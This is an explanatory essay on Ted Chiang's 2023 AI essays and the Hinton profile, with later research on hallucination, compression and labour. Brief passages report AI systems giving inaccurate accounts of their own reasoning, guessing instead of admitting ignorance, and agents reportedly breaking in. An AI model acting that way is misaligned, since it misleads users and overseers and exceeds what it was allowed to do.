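# The New Yorker on AI risk in 2023: Ted Chiang's essays, the Geoffrey Hinton profile and the OpenAI board crisis

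## ChatGPT in early 2023 and Ted Chiang's "blurry JPEG" essay

OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections and hold what it has learned, until its predictions come close to what people wrote. To answer a question, the model predicts one piece of text, adds it to the text so far, and repeats.

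On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed this "pause letter", including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

The New Yorker published four widely read articles on AI in 2023. Two were essays by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (9 February) and *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?* (4 May), which turns from the technology to the companies that use it. Joshua Rothman's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (13 November), written for a special AI issue, profiles Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies current AI systems. Charles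 Duhigg's *The Inside Story of Microsoft's Partnership with OpenAI* (1 December) is a reported narrative that includes the firing of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The magazine also ran other AI pieces, among them Matthew Hutson's *Can We Stop Runaway A.I.?*

### The photocopier and the copy of the Web

Chiang's February essay opens with a photocopier error. In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied a floor plan whose three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. On the copy, all three rooms were labelled 14.13. The company asked the computer scientist David Kriesel to investigate. The Xerox machine scanned each page and compressed the image before printing it, using a format that saves space by storing a single copy of regions that look alike. It had judged the three labels similar enough to store only one, which it then printed three times. Xerox released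 a patch in 2014. Chiang's main point is that the wrong numbers were printed clearly, so readers didn't get the warning that a smudge would have given them.

Lossless compression restores a file exactly, which is why people use it for text and computer programs. Lossy compression saves more space by discarding information, so it restores only an approximation. Chiang asks the reader to imagine losing the Internet for good and having a private server with room for only one per cent of the Web's text. Lossless compression can't make the text that small, so you write a program that finds statistical regularities in the text and stores those instead, at a ratio of a hundred to one. You can then ask the server questions and get the gist of an answer, but never an exact quotation, because it doesn't store the words. Chiang argues that ChatGPT is much the same, except that its fluent grammar hides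 how approximate its answers are. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) called it "a brilliant analogy" the day the essay was published.

The part about quotations is easy to check, and it is wrong as stated. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens (words or parts of words), and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least one in a thousand. This is a higher bar than it sounds, because even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. In books published after a model's training, only copyright notices and popular quotations came near the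 threshold.

Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized much more of a few. Passages it would reproduce word for word at least half the time make up 43% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and those it would reproduce at least 1% of the time make up 91%. Starting from the book's first few words, Cooper and colleagues extracted a near-perfect copy of the whole book from the model. For Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, the coverage stayed below 0.4%.

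Chiang is therefore about right for the average text and badly wrong for some famous ones. This weakens the analogy, because a JPEG blurs a whole picture to roughly the same degree, while a language model can retain one book in detail and lose nearly all of another.

A week after the essay, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow raised a different objection in *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), on the blog Computational Complexity. He argues that ChatGPT, unlike a JPEG, doesn't need to restore a particular original, because many other articles on the same topic would have done as well as the real Wikipedia article or better. Fortnow treats the real article as one random draw from all the articles someone might have written. Training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water from orange juice to make concentrate, and the chatbot adds fresh randomness to produce an article.

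Fortnow also puts this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs a text x. That length splits roughly into two parts:

|p| + log m ≈ K(x)

Here p is a program that describes a set of m acceptable texts, and log m is the number of bits needed to pick x out of the set. On this view, a good model keeps p and can discard the bits that pick out x.

A commenter under the post replied that Chiang's "original picture" was the knowledge in the text, not its exact wording. Fortnow seems right about wording, and the commenter seems right about facts. A person's date of birth can't be inferred from the rest of the page, so to a statistical learner it looks as random as the choice between "big" and "large". A model that adds new randomness may well produce an incorrect date of birth.

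### Hallucinations as compression artifacts

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement produced by a language model. Chiang explains hallucinations as compression artifacts, like the wrong labels on the floor plan. If a program has to reconstruct a text after discarding 99% of it, much of the result will be made up. Chiang adds that lossy formats often fill gaps by interpolation, for example by restoring a lost pixel as the average of the pixels around it. When ChatGPT is asked to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence, it similarly produces text that lies between the two.

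Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical account that supports part of this. They assume perfect training text, without a single false statement. They then compare the task of writing valid statements with the task of sorting statements into valid and invalid, and show that any model that writes can also serve as a sorter. Leaving out some correction terms, which are usually small, this gives

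error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting

Sorting produces errors where facts follow no pattern, so writing must produce errors there too. The analysis covers base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a base model's hallucination rate should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model would be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

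So clean data would not fix the problem, as Chiang's analogy implies, but the reason is different. The share of facts that appear only once in the training text matters because, by an old argument of Alan Turing's, it estimates how many facts of the same kind the text leaves out. A lossless copy of the Web would lack those facts too. Some of the errors Chiang attributes to lossy storage occur because the model never had the facts and tends to answer anyway.

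Researchers have partly traced the mechanism behind that habit. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a circuit in the model leads it to reply that it lacks the information to answer. When a question names something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature switches that circuit off. Asked about an unknown "Michael Batkin", the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, it said quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, but the intervention did change the answer. The software that opens a JPEG has no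 comparable mechanism to switch on or off.

### Compression and understanding

Chiang takes seriously the possibility that compression and understanding are related. Since 2006 the AI researcher Marcus Hutter has offered a cash prize for lossless compression of a one-gigabyte piece of Wikipedia. The zip format compresses it to about 300 megabytes, and the record when Chiang wrote was 115 megabytes. Hutter thinks the greatest compression comes from understanding the text. For example, a program that can apply the rule that force equals mass times acceleration can omit many words from the physics pages because it can reconstruct them.

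Chiang then sets ChatGPT apart from the prize, partly because it does not reproduce its source exactly. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, a paper with Hutter among its authors, show that the gap is smaller than it looks. Any model that predicts text can compress it losslessly, by a method called arithmetic coding:

1. Take the interval from 0 to 1 and divide it among the possible next letters, giving each a share equal to its predicted probability.
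2. Keep the share that belongs to the letter that actually came next, and divide that in the same way.
3. At the end of the text, store a number that lies inside the remaining interval.

Anyone with the same model can retrace the steps and recover every letter. Good predictions leave a wide interval, which takes few digits to specify. A text that the model gives probability P takes about −log₂ P bits to encode. Training a language model minimises the average of this quantity, so the standard training method is already a search for the best lossless compressor.

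In their tests, DeepMind's model Chinchilla 70B reduced Hutter's Wikipedia file to 8.3% of its size, against 32.3% for the common program gzip. But the decoder also needs the model, and including its weights, about 140 gigabytes, brings the total to 14,008% of the original file's size. The 8.3% figure also overstates how well Chinchilla compresses unfamiliar text, because its training text included Wikipedia. Its results on photographs and recorded speech are harder to explain by familiarity with the data. Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, yet it compressed them more than PNG and FLAC, formats designed for images and sound.

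A chatbot's answers are still lossy, because they use the model's predictions without the stored corrections, so none of this refutes Chiang. But it does bring the models closer to Hutter's argument than Chiang allows. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) finds that models which compress unfamiliar text better also score higher on benchmarks. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) places this result in a line of thought going back to Claude Shannon in 1948. Hinton goes further in Rothman's profile and argues that good prediction requires understanding.

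### Arithmetic, then and now

Chiang uses arithmetic as his test of understanding. The best way to compress a file of a million worked sums would be to derive the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator program. GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT, had not derived those rules. It nearly always got two-digit sums right but only about 10% of five-digit ones, and its mistakes suggested that it failed to carry the 1.

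The figures are correct. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives 100% for two-digit addition and 9–10% for five-digit operations. It also mentions the missing 1 but, unlike Chiang, treats it as a sign that the model was attempting the calculation instead of looking up a memorised answer. A later test favours Chiang. In *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021), GPT-3 correctly added 12345678 and 87654321 to get 99999999, but gave the same answer for 12345678 and 8765432, which add up to 21111110.

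*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, traces how a newer model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One path estimates that the sum is somewhere near 92. Another works out the last digit exactly, from a memorised table in which 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes adding the ones and carrying the 1, which is not what it did. Chiang had complained that GPT-3 could not make use of the Web's many explanations of carrying. Claude 3.5 Haiku did learn to repeat those explanations, but it did not use them to calculate this sum.

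Whether that is arithmetic or a better approximation of it, the model is doing more than matching familiar phrases, because it uses the same table entry for bare sums and for journal volumes. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, it uses the entry for 6 and 9 to get from volume 36 to the year 1995. When the researchers swapped in the entry for 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998. Small models can fall well short of this. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) finds that Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, does not learn general rules of addition.

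By late 2026 AI models were solving problems far harder than five-digit sums. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In October OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch reported that month that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later over a sign error.

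A blurred copy of the Web could not supply a proof of an open conjecture, because the Web does not contain one. Chiang was right about GPT-3, but he was mistaken to treat its failure at school arithmetic as evidence of what this kind of system could come to do. Developers now also train models further by rewarding correct solutions, and let them write out their working at length before they answer. The analogy does not cover these changes, because neither amounts to storing a copy of anything.

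Chiang also offers an explanation of why ChatGPT seems to understand. A lossless ChatGPT would answer every question with a verbatim quotation, and we would think of it as a slightly better search engine. Because it paraphrases, it reminds us of a student who puts ideas in her own words. This explains well why people are easily impressed, but it leaves open whether they are ever right to be. Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found one step for "Dallas is in Texas" and another for "the capital of Texas is Austin". When they replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which shows that Claude was doing something other than rewording a stored sentence.

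### Can developers remove fabrication?

Chiang accepts blur in a search engine when it means restating information in other words, but not when it means making information up. He leaves open whether developers can keep the first kind and eliminate the second, and expects an answer "in the near future".

In principle they can. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator, which otherwise replies "I don't know", would never hallucinate. They hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Why, then, do finished chatbots still produce them? OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's plain-language account of the same research, blames the way developers score their models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing pays. On one test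 of factual questions the two models compared like this:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by accuracy alone puts the first model ahead, though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t with each question and deduct t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the exams, but accuracy-only scoring does reward guessing, as anyone can confirm with simple arithmetic.

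The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) built a benchmark on this principle, AA-Omniscience, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which the model guessed instead of declining. In November 2026 the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, a few weeks after reporting 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A roughly fifteenfold difference between two leading models suggests that compression alone doesn't explain why models make things up. Progress has also been uneven. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that the earlier GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, but the rate was higher again for GPT-6.2 Astra.

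A model can score well on guessing by declining to answer nearly every question, so a low rate doesn't show that it knows much. In a September 2026 table from Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the model that guessed least, at 1%, was the very small MiniCPM5-1B, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. The numbers also depend heavily on who measures them and how. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI's launch post first gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2% and changed it to 2% the same day, both far below 51%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate.

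So the answer to Chiang's question is that developers can greatly reduce fabrication if they let their models answer fewer questions, but several have not yet done so.

### Training on a model's own output

Chiang proposed a test that could count against the analogy. Repeatedly saving a JPEG makes it worse, like photocopying a photocopy. If language models are lossy in the same way, their output should make poor training material. Chiang predicted that OpenAI would try hard to keep such text out of GPT-4's training data. He added that if models ever wrote text as good as their input, the analogy would "no longer be applicable".

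We can learn little from the prediction about GPT-4, because OpenAI says it finished training the model in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released to the public, and the company did not disclose what the training data contained.

Later experiments found the photocopy effect. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next on the first one's output, and repeated the process. Rare material disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church building produced a list of jackrabbits. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues then showed, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), that the effect depends largely on discarding the original text. If each generation trains on the real text plus all the synthetic text so far, the error stays within a fixed bound.

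Meanwhile, developers began routinely using synthetic data, which is text generated by one model and used to train another. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model whose initial training mix was about 40% synthetic. The model outscored GPT-4o, its teacher model, on tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a set of smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model, after discarding reasoning that led to wrong answers.

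A photocopier passes on every copy, good or bad, but a developer can generate many solutions to a problem, check them, keep the correct ones and discard the rest. The checking adds information that the generating model did not reliably have. By Chiang's own criterion, the analogy no longer holds for text that someone can check, such as mathematics and code. There is still good evidence for the warning about a blurrier Web when models are repeatedly trained on unfiltered generated prose.

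### Drafting with a chatbot

The last part of the essay is about writing and depends least on compression. Chiang thinks that letting ChatGPT produce the routine parts or a first draft, so that the writer can concentrate on the rest, is a bad way to make original work. Writers produce a lot of unoriginal text before they produce anything original, and they learn by spending hours choosing words and rearranging sentences. He argues that a person's poor first draft is an original idea badly expressed, and that the writer can sense how far it falls short. The chatbot's draft states an unoriginal idea clearly, which leaves the writer nothing to be dissatisfied with.

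TWIML's *Writers: Dismiss ChatGPT at your peril* took the opposite side. Even before ChatGPT, readers had trouble telling machine writing from human writing. In the GPT-3 paper's experiment, people judging short news articles identified the machine-written ones with 52% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. Chiang could accept that result without changing his argument, which concerns what happens to the person who writes. It would hold just as well if the machine's draft were excellent. It is a strong argument about students, who write essays mainly for the practice, but a much weaker one about people who need a routine letter and don't want to become writers.

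## Ted Chiang's comparison of AI with McKinsey

In his second essay, *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?*, Chiang asks who will buy AI and what they will want it to do. He thinks AI is dangerous because it increases the power of capitalism, and he illustrates the danger by comparing AI to McKinsey & Company, a management consultancy that large companies and governments pay to tell them how to run themselves. He isn't convinced that AI will develop its own goals and stop people from turning it off.

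### The genie, King Midas and the consultant

People who worry about controlling AI often compare it to a genie that ruins people by granting their wishes literally. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has used the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, to show that a machine may do what you said instead of what you wanted. Chiang thinks this misses the moral of the story, because Midas went wrong through greed, which more careful wording would not have cured.

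Chiang objects to consultancies because they do what their clients want. Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, used McKinsey to find ways to "turbocharge" sales during an epidemic of addiction. Chiang also argues that consultancies made mass layoffs a normal way to raise share prices and executive pay, and he compares this to the prospect of managers using AI as a cheap replacement for workers.

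Clients are partly paying for an excuse, since managers can say that they merely followed expert advice. Chiang borrows the phrase "capital's willing executioners" from an anonymous former consultant's article, Current Affairs' *McKinsey & Company* (2019). *McKinsey Is Ultraprestigious. It's Also a Blight on the World* (Savage, 2023) identifies the author as the journalist Garrison Lovely. Lovely recalls that when consultants objected to work for a federal agency under the new Trump administration, a senior colleague reassured them that the firm did "execution, not policy". The team's slides carried the client's logo and rarely McKinsey's name, so a leaked copy would not lead back to the firm. Chiang sees companies using software as the same kind of excuse when they blame a decision on "the algorithm", which they commissioned themselves.

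Chiang doesn't discuss how refusal differs between consultants and AI. Lovely explains that refusing hardly mattered at McKinsey because a partner needed only enough willing people to staff a team, so one person's refusal changed who did the work but not whether it got done. Copies of an AI model, however, tend to refuse the same tasks. If the maker trains a model to refuse a task, the client can't get around this by using another copy and has to find another vendor. Chiang's argument therefore depends heavily on what other vendors will sell.

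### Why a well-meaning AI is not enough

Chiang next supposes that AI researchers build what many of them hope for, an entirely obedient system that repeatedly checks that it hasn't misread its instructions. He says it could still do as much harm as McKinsey has. The system would be aligned in the usual sense, since it would pursue the aims its makers or users intend, but whether it did good or harm would depend on those aims.

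A case from Lovely's article shows how this can happen even when nobody means harm. McKinsey had a contract to reduce violence in a prison. The consultants housed prisoners according to statistical predictors of violence, rewarded good behaviour and improved the officers' training, and Lovely thinks some of this probably helped. But he thought the main cause of the violence was the large number of people in prison, and when he brought up cash bail and mandatory minimum sentences, he learned that they were "out of scope". Everyone had understood the instructions, and an obedient machine would have stopped at the same point.

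Chiang compares building an AI that offers only solutions that are good for society to fighting McKinsey by founding a consultancy with better principles. He argues that the biggest companies would still hire McKinsey, because its advice does more for shareholders. Someone can always build an AI that puts shareholder value first, and he expects most companies to prefer it.

Chiang therefore replaces the paper-clip scenario, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paper clips turns the whole planet into them. In his version, corporations made more powerful by AI destroy the environment and the working class in pursuit of shareholder value, and capitalism is the machine that resists being switched off. He uses "capitalism" to mean the power of people with money over people who work, rather than buying and selling. Above all, he means the growing concentration of wealth, which he allows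 may not be intrinsic to capitalism.

Chiang points out that output per person in the United States has grown much faster than median household income since 1980. Personal computers and the Internet spread during that period, so he sees no reason to assume that gains from AI will reach most workers. Many AI developers propose a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as a response to job losses. Chiang likes the idea in general, but thinks that developers who invoke it are passing the problem to a government that has not enacted it. He compares this to accelerationism, the strategy of making things worse to force change, and warns that things can stay very bad for a long time. He also defends the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. In his account, they wanted fair pay and spared the machines of owners who paid it.

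The security expert Bruce Schneier called the essay "excellent" in Schneier on Security's *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023) and quoted the passage about the obedient machine. A reader commented that Chiang writes as if nobody could be both a worker and a shareholder, that jobs have become safer and goods better, and that the Luddites only destroyed things. The point about shareholders is fair, since many workers own shares through their pensions, but it doesn't much weaken a complaint about concentration, because a small pension holding gives its owner very little say.

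### The 2017 essay and the case against it

Chiang had worked out much of this in an earlier essay for BuzzFeed News, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017). The essay starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. Chiang argues that technology companies really do pursue their goals this single-mindedly. He says the AI lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether its course of action is a good idea. Corporations lack it too, he argues, because the market doesn't reward the people in charge for using theirs. He finds it ironic that technologists want to give AI friendly goals when society never did the same for Facebook or Amazon.

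In 2017 Chiang hoped companies would have a wake-up call and behave better, and he asked them "not to abandon capitalism completely". The McKinsey essay makes that hope harder to hold, because a company that behaved better would lose customers to one that didn't. Chiang still ends the essay by urging technologists to question whether more technology is always better, which is a little hard to reconcile with his own account of the market.

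The psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote the most substantial reply, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). Alexander agrees that corporations and a future superintelligence could be alike, since both would pursue a narrow goal while ignoring most of what people value. He denies that this makes the fear of AI absurd, just as the resemblance between stars and fusion power plants doesn't make fusion power impossible. He also objects to Chiang's claim that billionaires project their own ruthlessness onto machines, because such explanations are too easy to produce. He illustrates this with a made-up explanation that physicists imagined black holes because their own departments suck up all the university's money. He adds that the theory of AI risk came from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that Silicon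 Valley took it up later.

Chiang's essay questions whether AI is dangerous, though some of Alexander's readers defended him by saying that his subject was capitalism and that he had said nothing against the danger. Chiang accepts that the doomsayers' fears are probably genuine, then adds, "That doesn't mean they reflect a real threat."

Chiang's point about insight also weakens his own argument. He finds it odd that a machine could be brilliant yet unable to question its goal. But by his own account, corporations consist of people who can question their company's goals, and the companies pursue those goals anyway. Alexander makes the same point about Facebook, whose staff know that people value friendships offline but have no incentive to act on it. If the ability to question a goal doesn't restrain a company, there is little reason to expect it to restrain a machine.

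So companies may misuse AI, and people may also lose control of it. Evidence for one danger is not evidence against the other. Lovely, who supplied Chiang's phrase about executioners, came to hold roughly this view. He wrote Jacobin's cover story on the risk of extinction, *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). In *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, an interview with Robinson, he says that capitalist competition has driven many of the recent dangerous practices, but that the deeper cause is competition in general, including between countries. History supports him, since the Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons without pressure from shareholders.

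Chiang has a weak answer to this and a strong one. The weak one, which he gave in Vanity Fair's *We Have Built a Giant Treadmill That We Can't Get Off* (2023), is that nobody had built software smarter than humans. That was reasonable at the time, but it is a poor basis for confidence now that Anthropic's Claude has helped to find a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The strong answer is that the obedient machine he describes does harm whether or not disobedient ones are possible. If they are possible, those racing to build them are mostly companies, so rules that restrain companies would help with both problems.

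Schneier's use of Chiang has shifted in this direction. In *AI Risks* (Schneier on Security, 2023), he and Nathan Sanders cited Chiang for the view that fears of extinction are really fears of uncontrolled capitalism. In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (Schneier on Security, 2026), they started from a similar remark of Chiang's but warned against confusing technological problems with those of capitalism. These are hard to separate. Schneier and Sanders count chatbots' flattery as a technological problem, yet attribute it to developers' choice to please users, which looks a lot like a problem of incentives.

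### Jobs

Sanders and Schneier give an example that fits Chiang's claim about labour. An AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or the practice could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. The software is the same in both cases, and market incentives determine which one happens.

Call centres are a good place to look for the answer, because chatbots can do much of the work. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. The Philippine industry association, however, says its members added about 60,000 workers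 in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026).

Both figures can be right. The Philippine one comes from the industry, covers other outsourced office work as well as calls, and describes one country where labour is cheap. The decline Revelio found coincided with the spread of chatbots, but that doesn't prove chatbots caused it. Even if they did, losing about one job in twenty over nearly three years, in such an exposed occupation, is far from the destruction of a working class.

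The lower pay fits Chiang's argument better than the job count does, since his main concern is employers' power over workers. The journalist Brian Merchant has interviewed hundreds of workers affected by AI, and in Bateman and Merchant (2026), *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*, he describes bosses using it as leverage to deskill and destabilise them. A credible threat of replacement can hold down wages without any layoffs, and employment figures would not show this effect.

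### Who takes the blame

McKinsey was eventually held responsible for its advice to Purdue Pharma. The Justice Department's *McKinsey Will Pay $650 Million, Cease Work Relating to Controlled Substances* (2024) announced the first case in which a management consultancy bore criminal responsibility for advice that led a client to commit a crime. But the settlement came eleven years after the 2013 contract to "turbocharge" OxyContin sales. According to ABC News' *McKinsey & Company agrees to pay $650M for helping Purdue Pharma*, the firm avoids prosecution if it pays and meets certain conditions for five years.

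California is trying to hold OpenAI responsible for a break-in by the company's agents in July. The state argues that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). If the court agrees, OpenAI will not be able to defend itself by blaming the agents.

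However, OpenAI both made and ran those agents, while Chiang is mainly concerned with companies that hide behind a system they bought or commissioned. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small case in British Columbia, is closer to his concern. The airline's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay.

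So courts can reject the excuse when someone has suffered a legal wrong and can show what caused it. But many of the decisions Chiang has in mind, such as mass layoffs, are usually lawful. In those cases the excuse protects managers from blame by their staff and the public, and a lawsuit can't remove that protection.

### Whether restrained AI loses in the market

Chiang's prediction that companies will pass over a principled AI has some support from inside the industry. Lovely cites OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to work out how to control superintelligent AI. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had at the time. About a year later the team no longer existed, and it had reportedly never received the full 20%. A senior person at one AI company told Lovely that voluntary safety commitments work well enough until a company gets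 close to human-level AI, when the incentive to be first becomes too strong.

Anthropic looks like a counterexample. It presents itself as the cautious company and has sold products with restrictions that customers can notice. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Buyers did not leave, and in November the company held the largest initial public offering on record. The Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) put its value after the first day of trading at roughly $1.75 trillion. Investors evidently don't think caution will drive customers away.

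Chiang could reply that this is the wrong kind of caution. Anthropic's safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing its models, for example to break into computers, and few companies lose money because their AI won't help with that. Many may even pay extra for a vendor less likely to embarrass them. The safeguards don't stop a customer from using Claude to replace its employees, and saving labour is a large part of what makes the product worth buying. Anthropic's success shows that a vendor can refuse to help with crimes and still prosper, but Anthropic doesn't sell the kind of AI Chiang's claim was about, one that turns down profitable, legal work because it makes people's lives worse.

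## Joshua Rothman's profile of Geoffrey Hinton

Unlike Chiang, who thinks AI is dangerous because of the people who will own it, Geoffrey Hinton thinks it may become dangerous in its own right. Joshua Rothman's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (November 2023) sets out Hinton's reasons.

In the 1970s, when Hinton was a doctoral student in Edinburgh, most AI researchers tried to write down what a machine should know as facts and rules. Hinton wanted networks of artificial neurons to learn it for themselves. In 1983 he and Terrence Sejnowski described the Boltzmann machine, a network that learns by comparing real examples with ones it makes up. For two connected neurons, the rule is roughly

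change in weight ∝ (how often both are active with real examples) − (how often both are active with made-up ones)

Over many rounds the made-up examples come to resemble the real ones, and nobody has to label anything. But as Boltzmann machines grew, their built-in randomness tended to overwhelm them. In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams demonstrated another method, backpropagation. It measures the error in a network's output, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed, and changes each weight a little to reduce the error. Hinton told Rothman he finds backpropagation intellectually unsatisfying, but "it just works better". Developers still use it to train large language models.

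In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, used backpropagation to train AlexNet, an eight-layer network that recognised objects in photographs far better than its rivals. (Sutskever, by then an OpenAI director, voted to fire Sam Altman four days after the profile appeared.) Google bought their company for $44 million, and Hinton worked at Google until May 2023. He resigned so he could talk about the dangers of AI, according to Hamilton's *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* (2023).

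### How Rothman reported it

Rothman, the magazine's ideas editor, took an online course in linear algebra and then spent four nights on Hinton's small island in Lake Huron. He later told Chip Scanlan, who annotated the profile for the journalism site Nieman Storyboard, that he had talked to about a dozen people on background but quoted only a few, to keep the story focused on Hinton. He spoke to the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio only after the visit, because he wanted to meet Hinton before hearing other people's views.

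The profile portrays Hinton vividly but includes little debate. LeCun is the only person quoted as disagreeing with Hinton about the danger, and the people who doubt that AI understands anything appear as unnamed "skeptics".

Rothman also told Scanlan that Hinton's warning was "a peg" for the piece, and that its real subject was whether artificial intelligence is a kind of real intelligence. The warning and the question are closely connected, because Hinton began to worry when he decided that these systems might already be as good as people.

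### Prediction and understanding

Sceptics call language models glorified autocomplete. Hinton accepts the description and argues from it:

1. Training pushes a model to get better at predicting the next word.
2. To predict the next word really well, you have to understand what the text says.
3. So training a model to predict really well forces it to understand.

Hinton says that understanding is "the only way" to predict well, and people dispute this step of his argument. Chiang's compression analogy suggests that a model could instead store a vast number of statistical regularities. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that understanding is often the most efficient way to predict well and that training will sometimes find it. The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku fit this claim better. The model combined two facts to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, but its explanation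 of how it did addition didn't match the method it had used.

Hinton's favourite evidence is ChatGPT's explanation of a joke. When someone from Fox News asked him for an interview, he drafted the reply "Fox News is an oxy moron", then asked ChatGPT to explain it. ChatGPT first said the sentence implied that Fox News was fake news. After Hinton pointed out the gap in "oxy moron", it added that the pun compares the channel to OxyContin, an addictive painkiller. The answer amazed him. Few web pages can have explained that pun, so ChatGPT probably wasn't repeating one. But it missed the pun until he gave it a hint, and this was a single conversation.

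The journalist Robert Wright, who first interviewed Hinton in 1983, instead cites test results in Wright (2026), *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*. GPT-3 correctly answered 40% of questions about what other people believe or feel, and GPT-4 answered 95%. Those figures come from an early draft by the psychologist Michal Kosinski. The version published in 2024 used stricter controls and put GPT-4 at 75%, about the level of a six-year-old. That is still a large improvement in a skill that nobody had programmed into either model and that emerged as a by-product of training.

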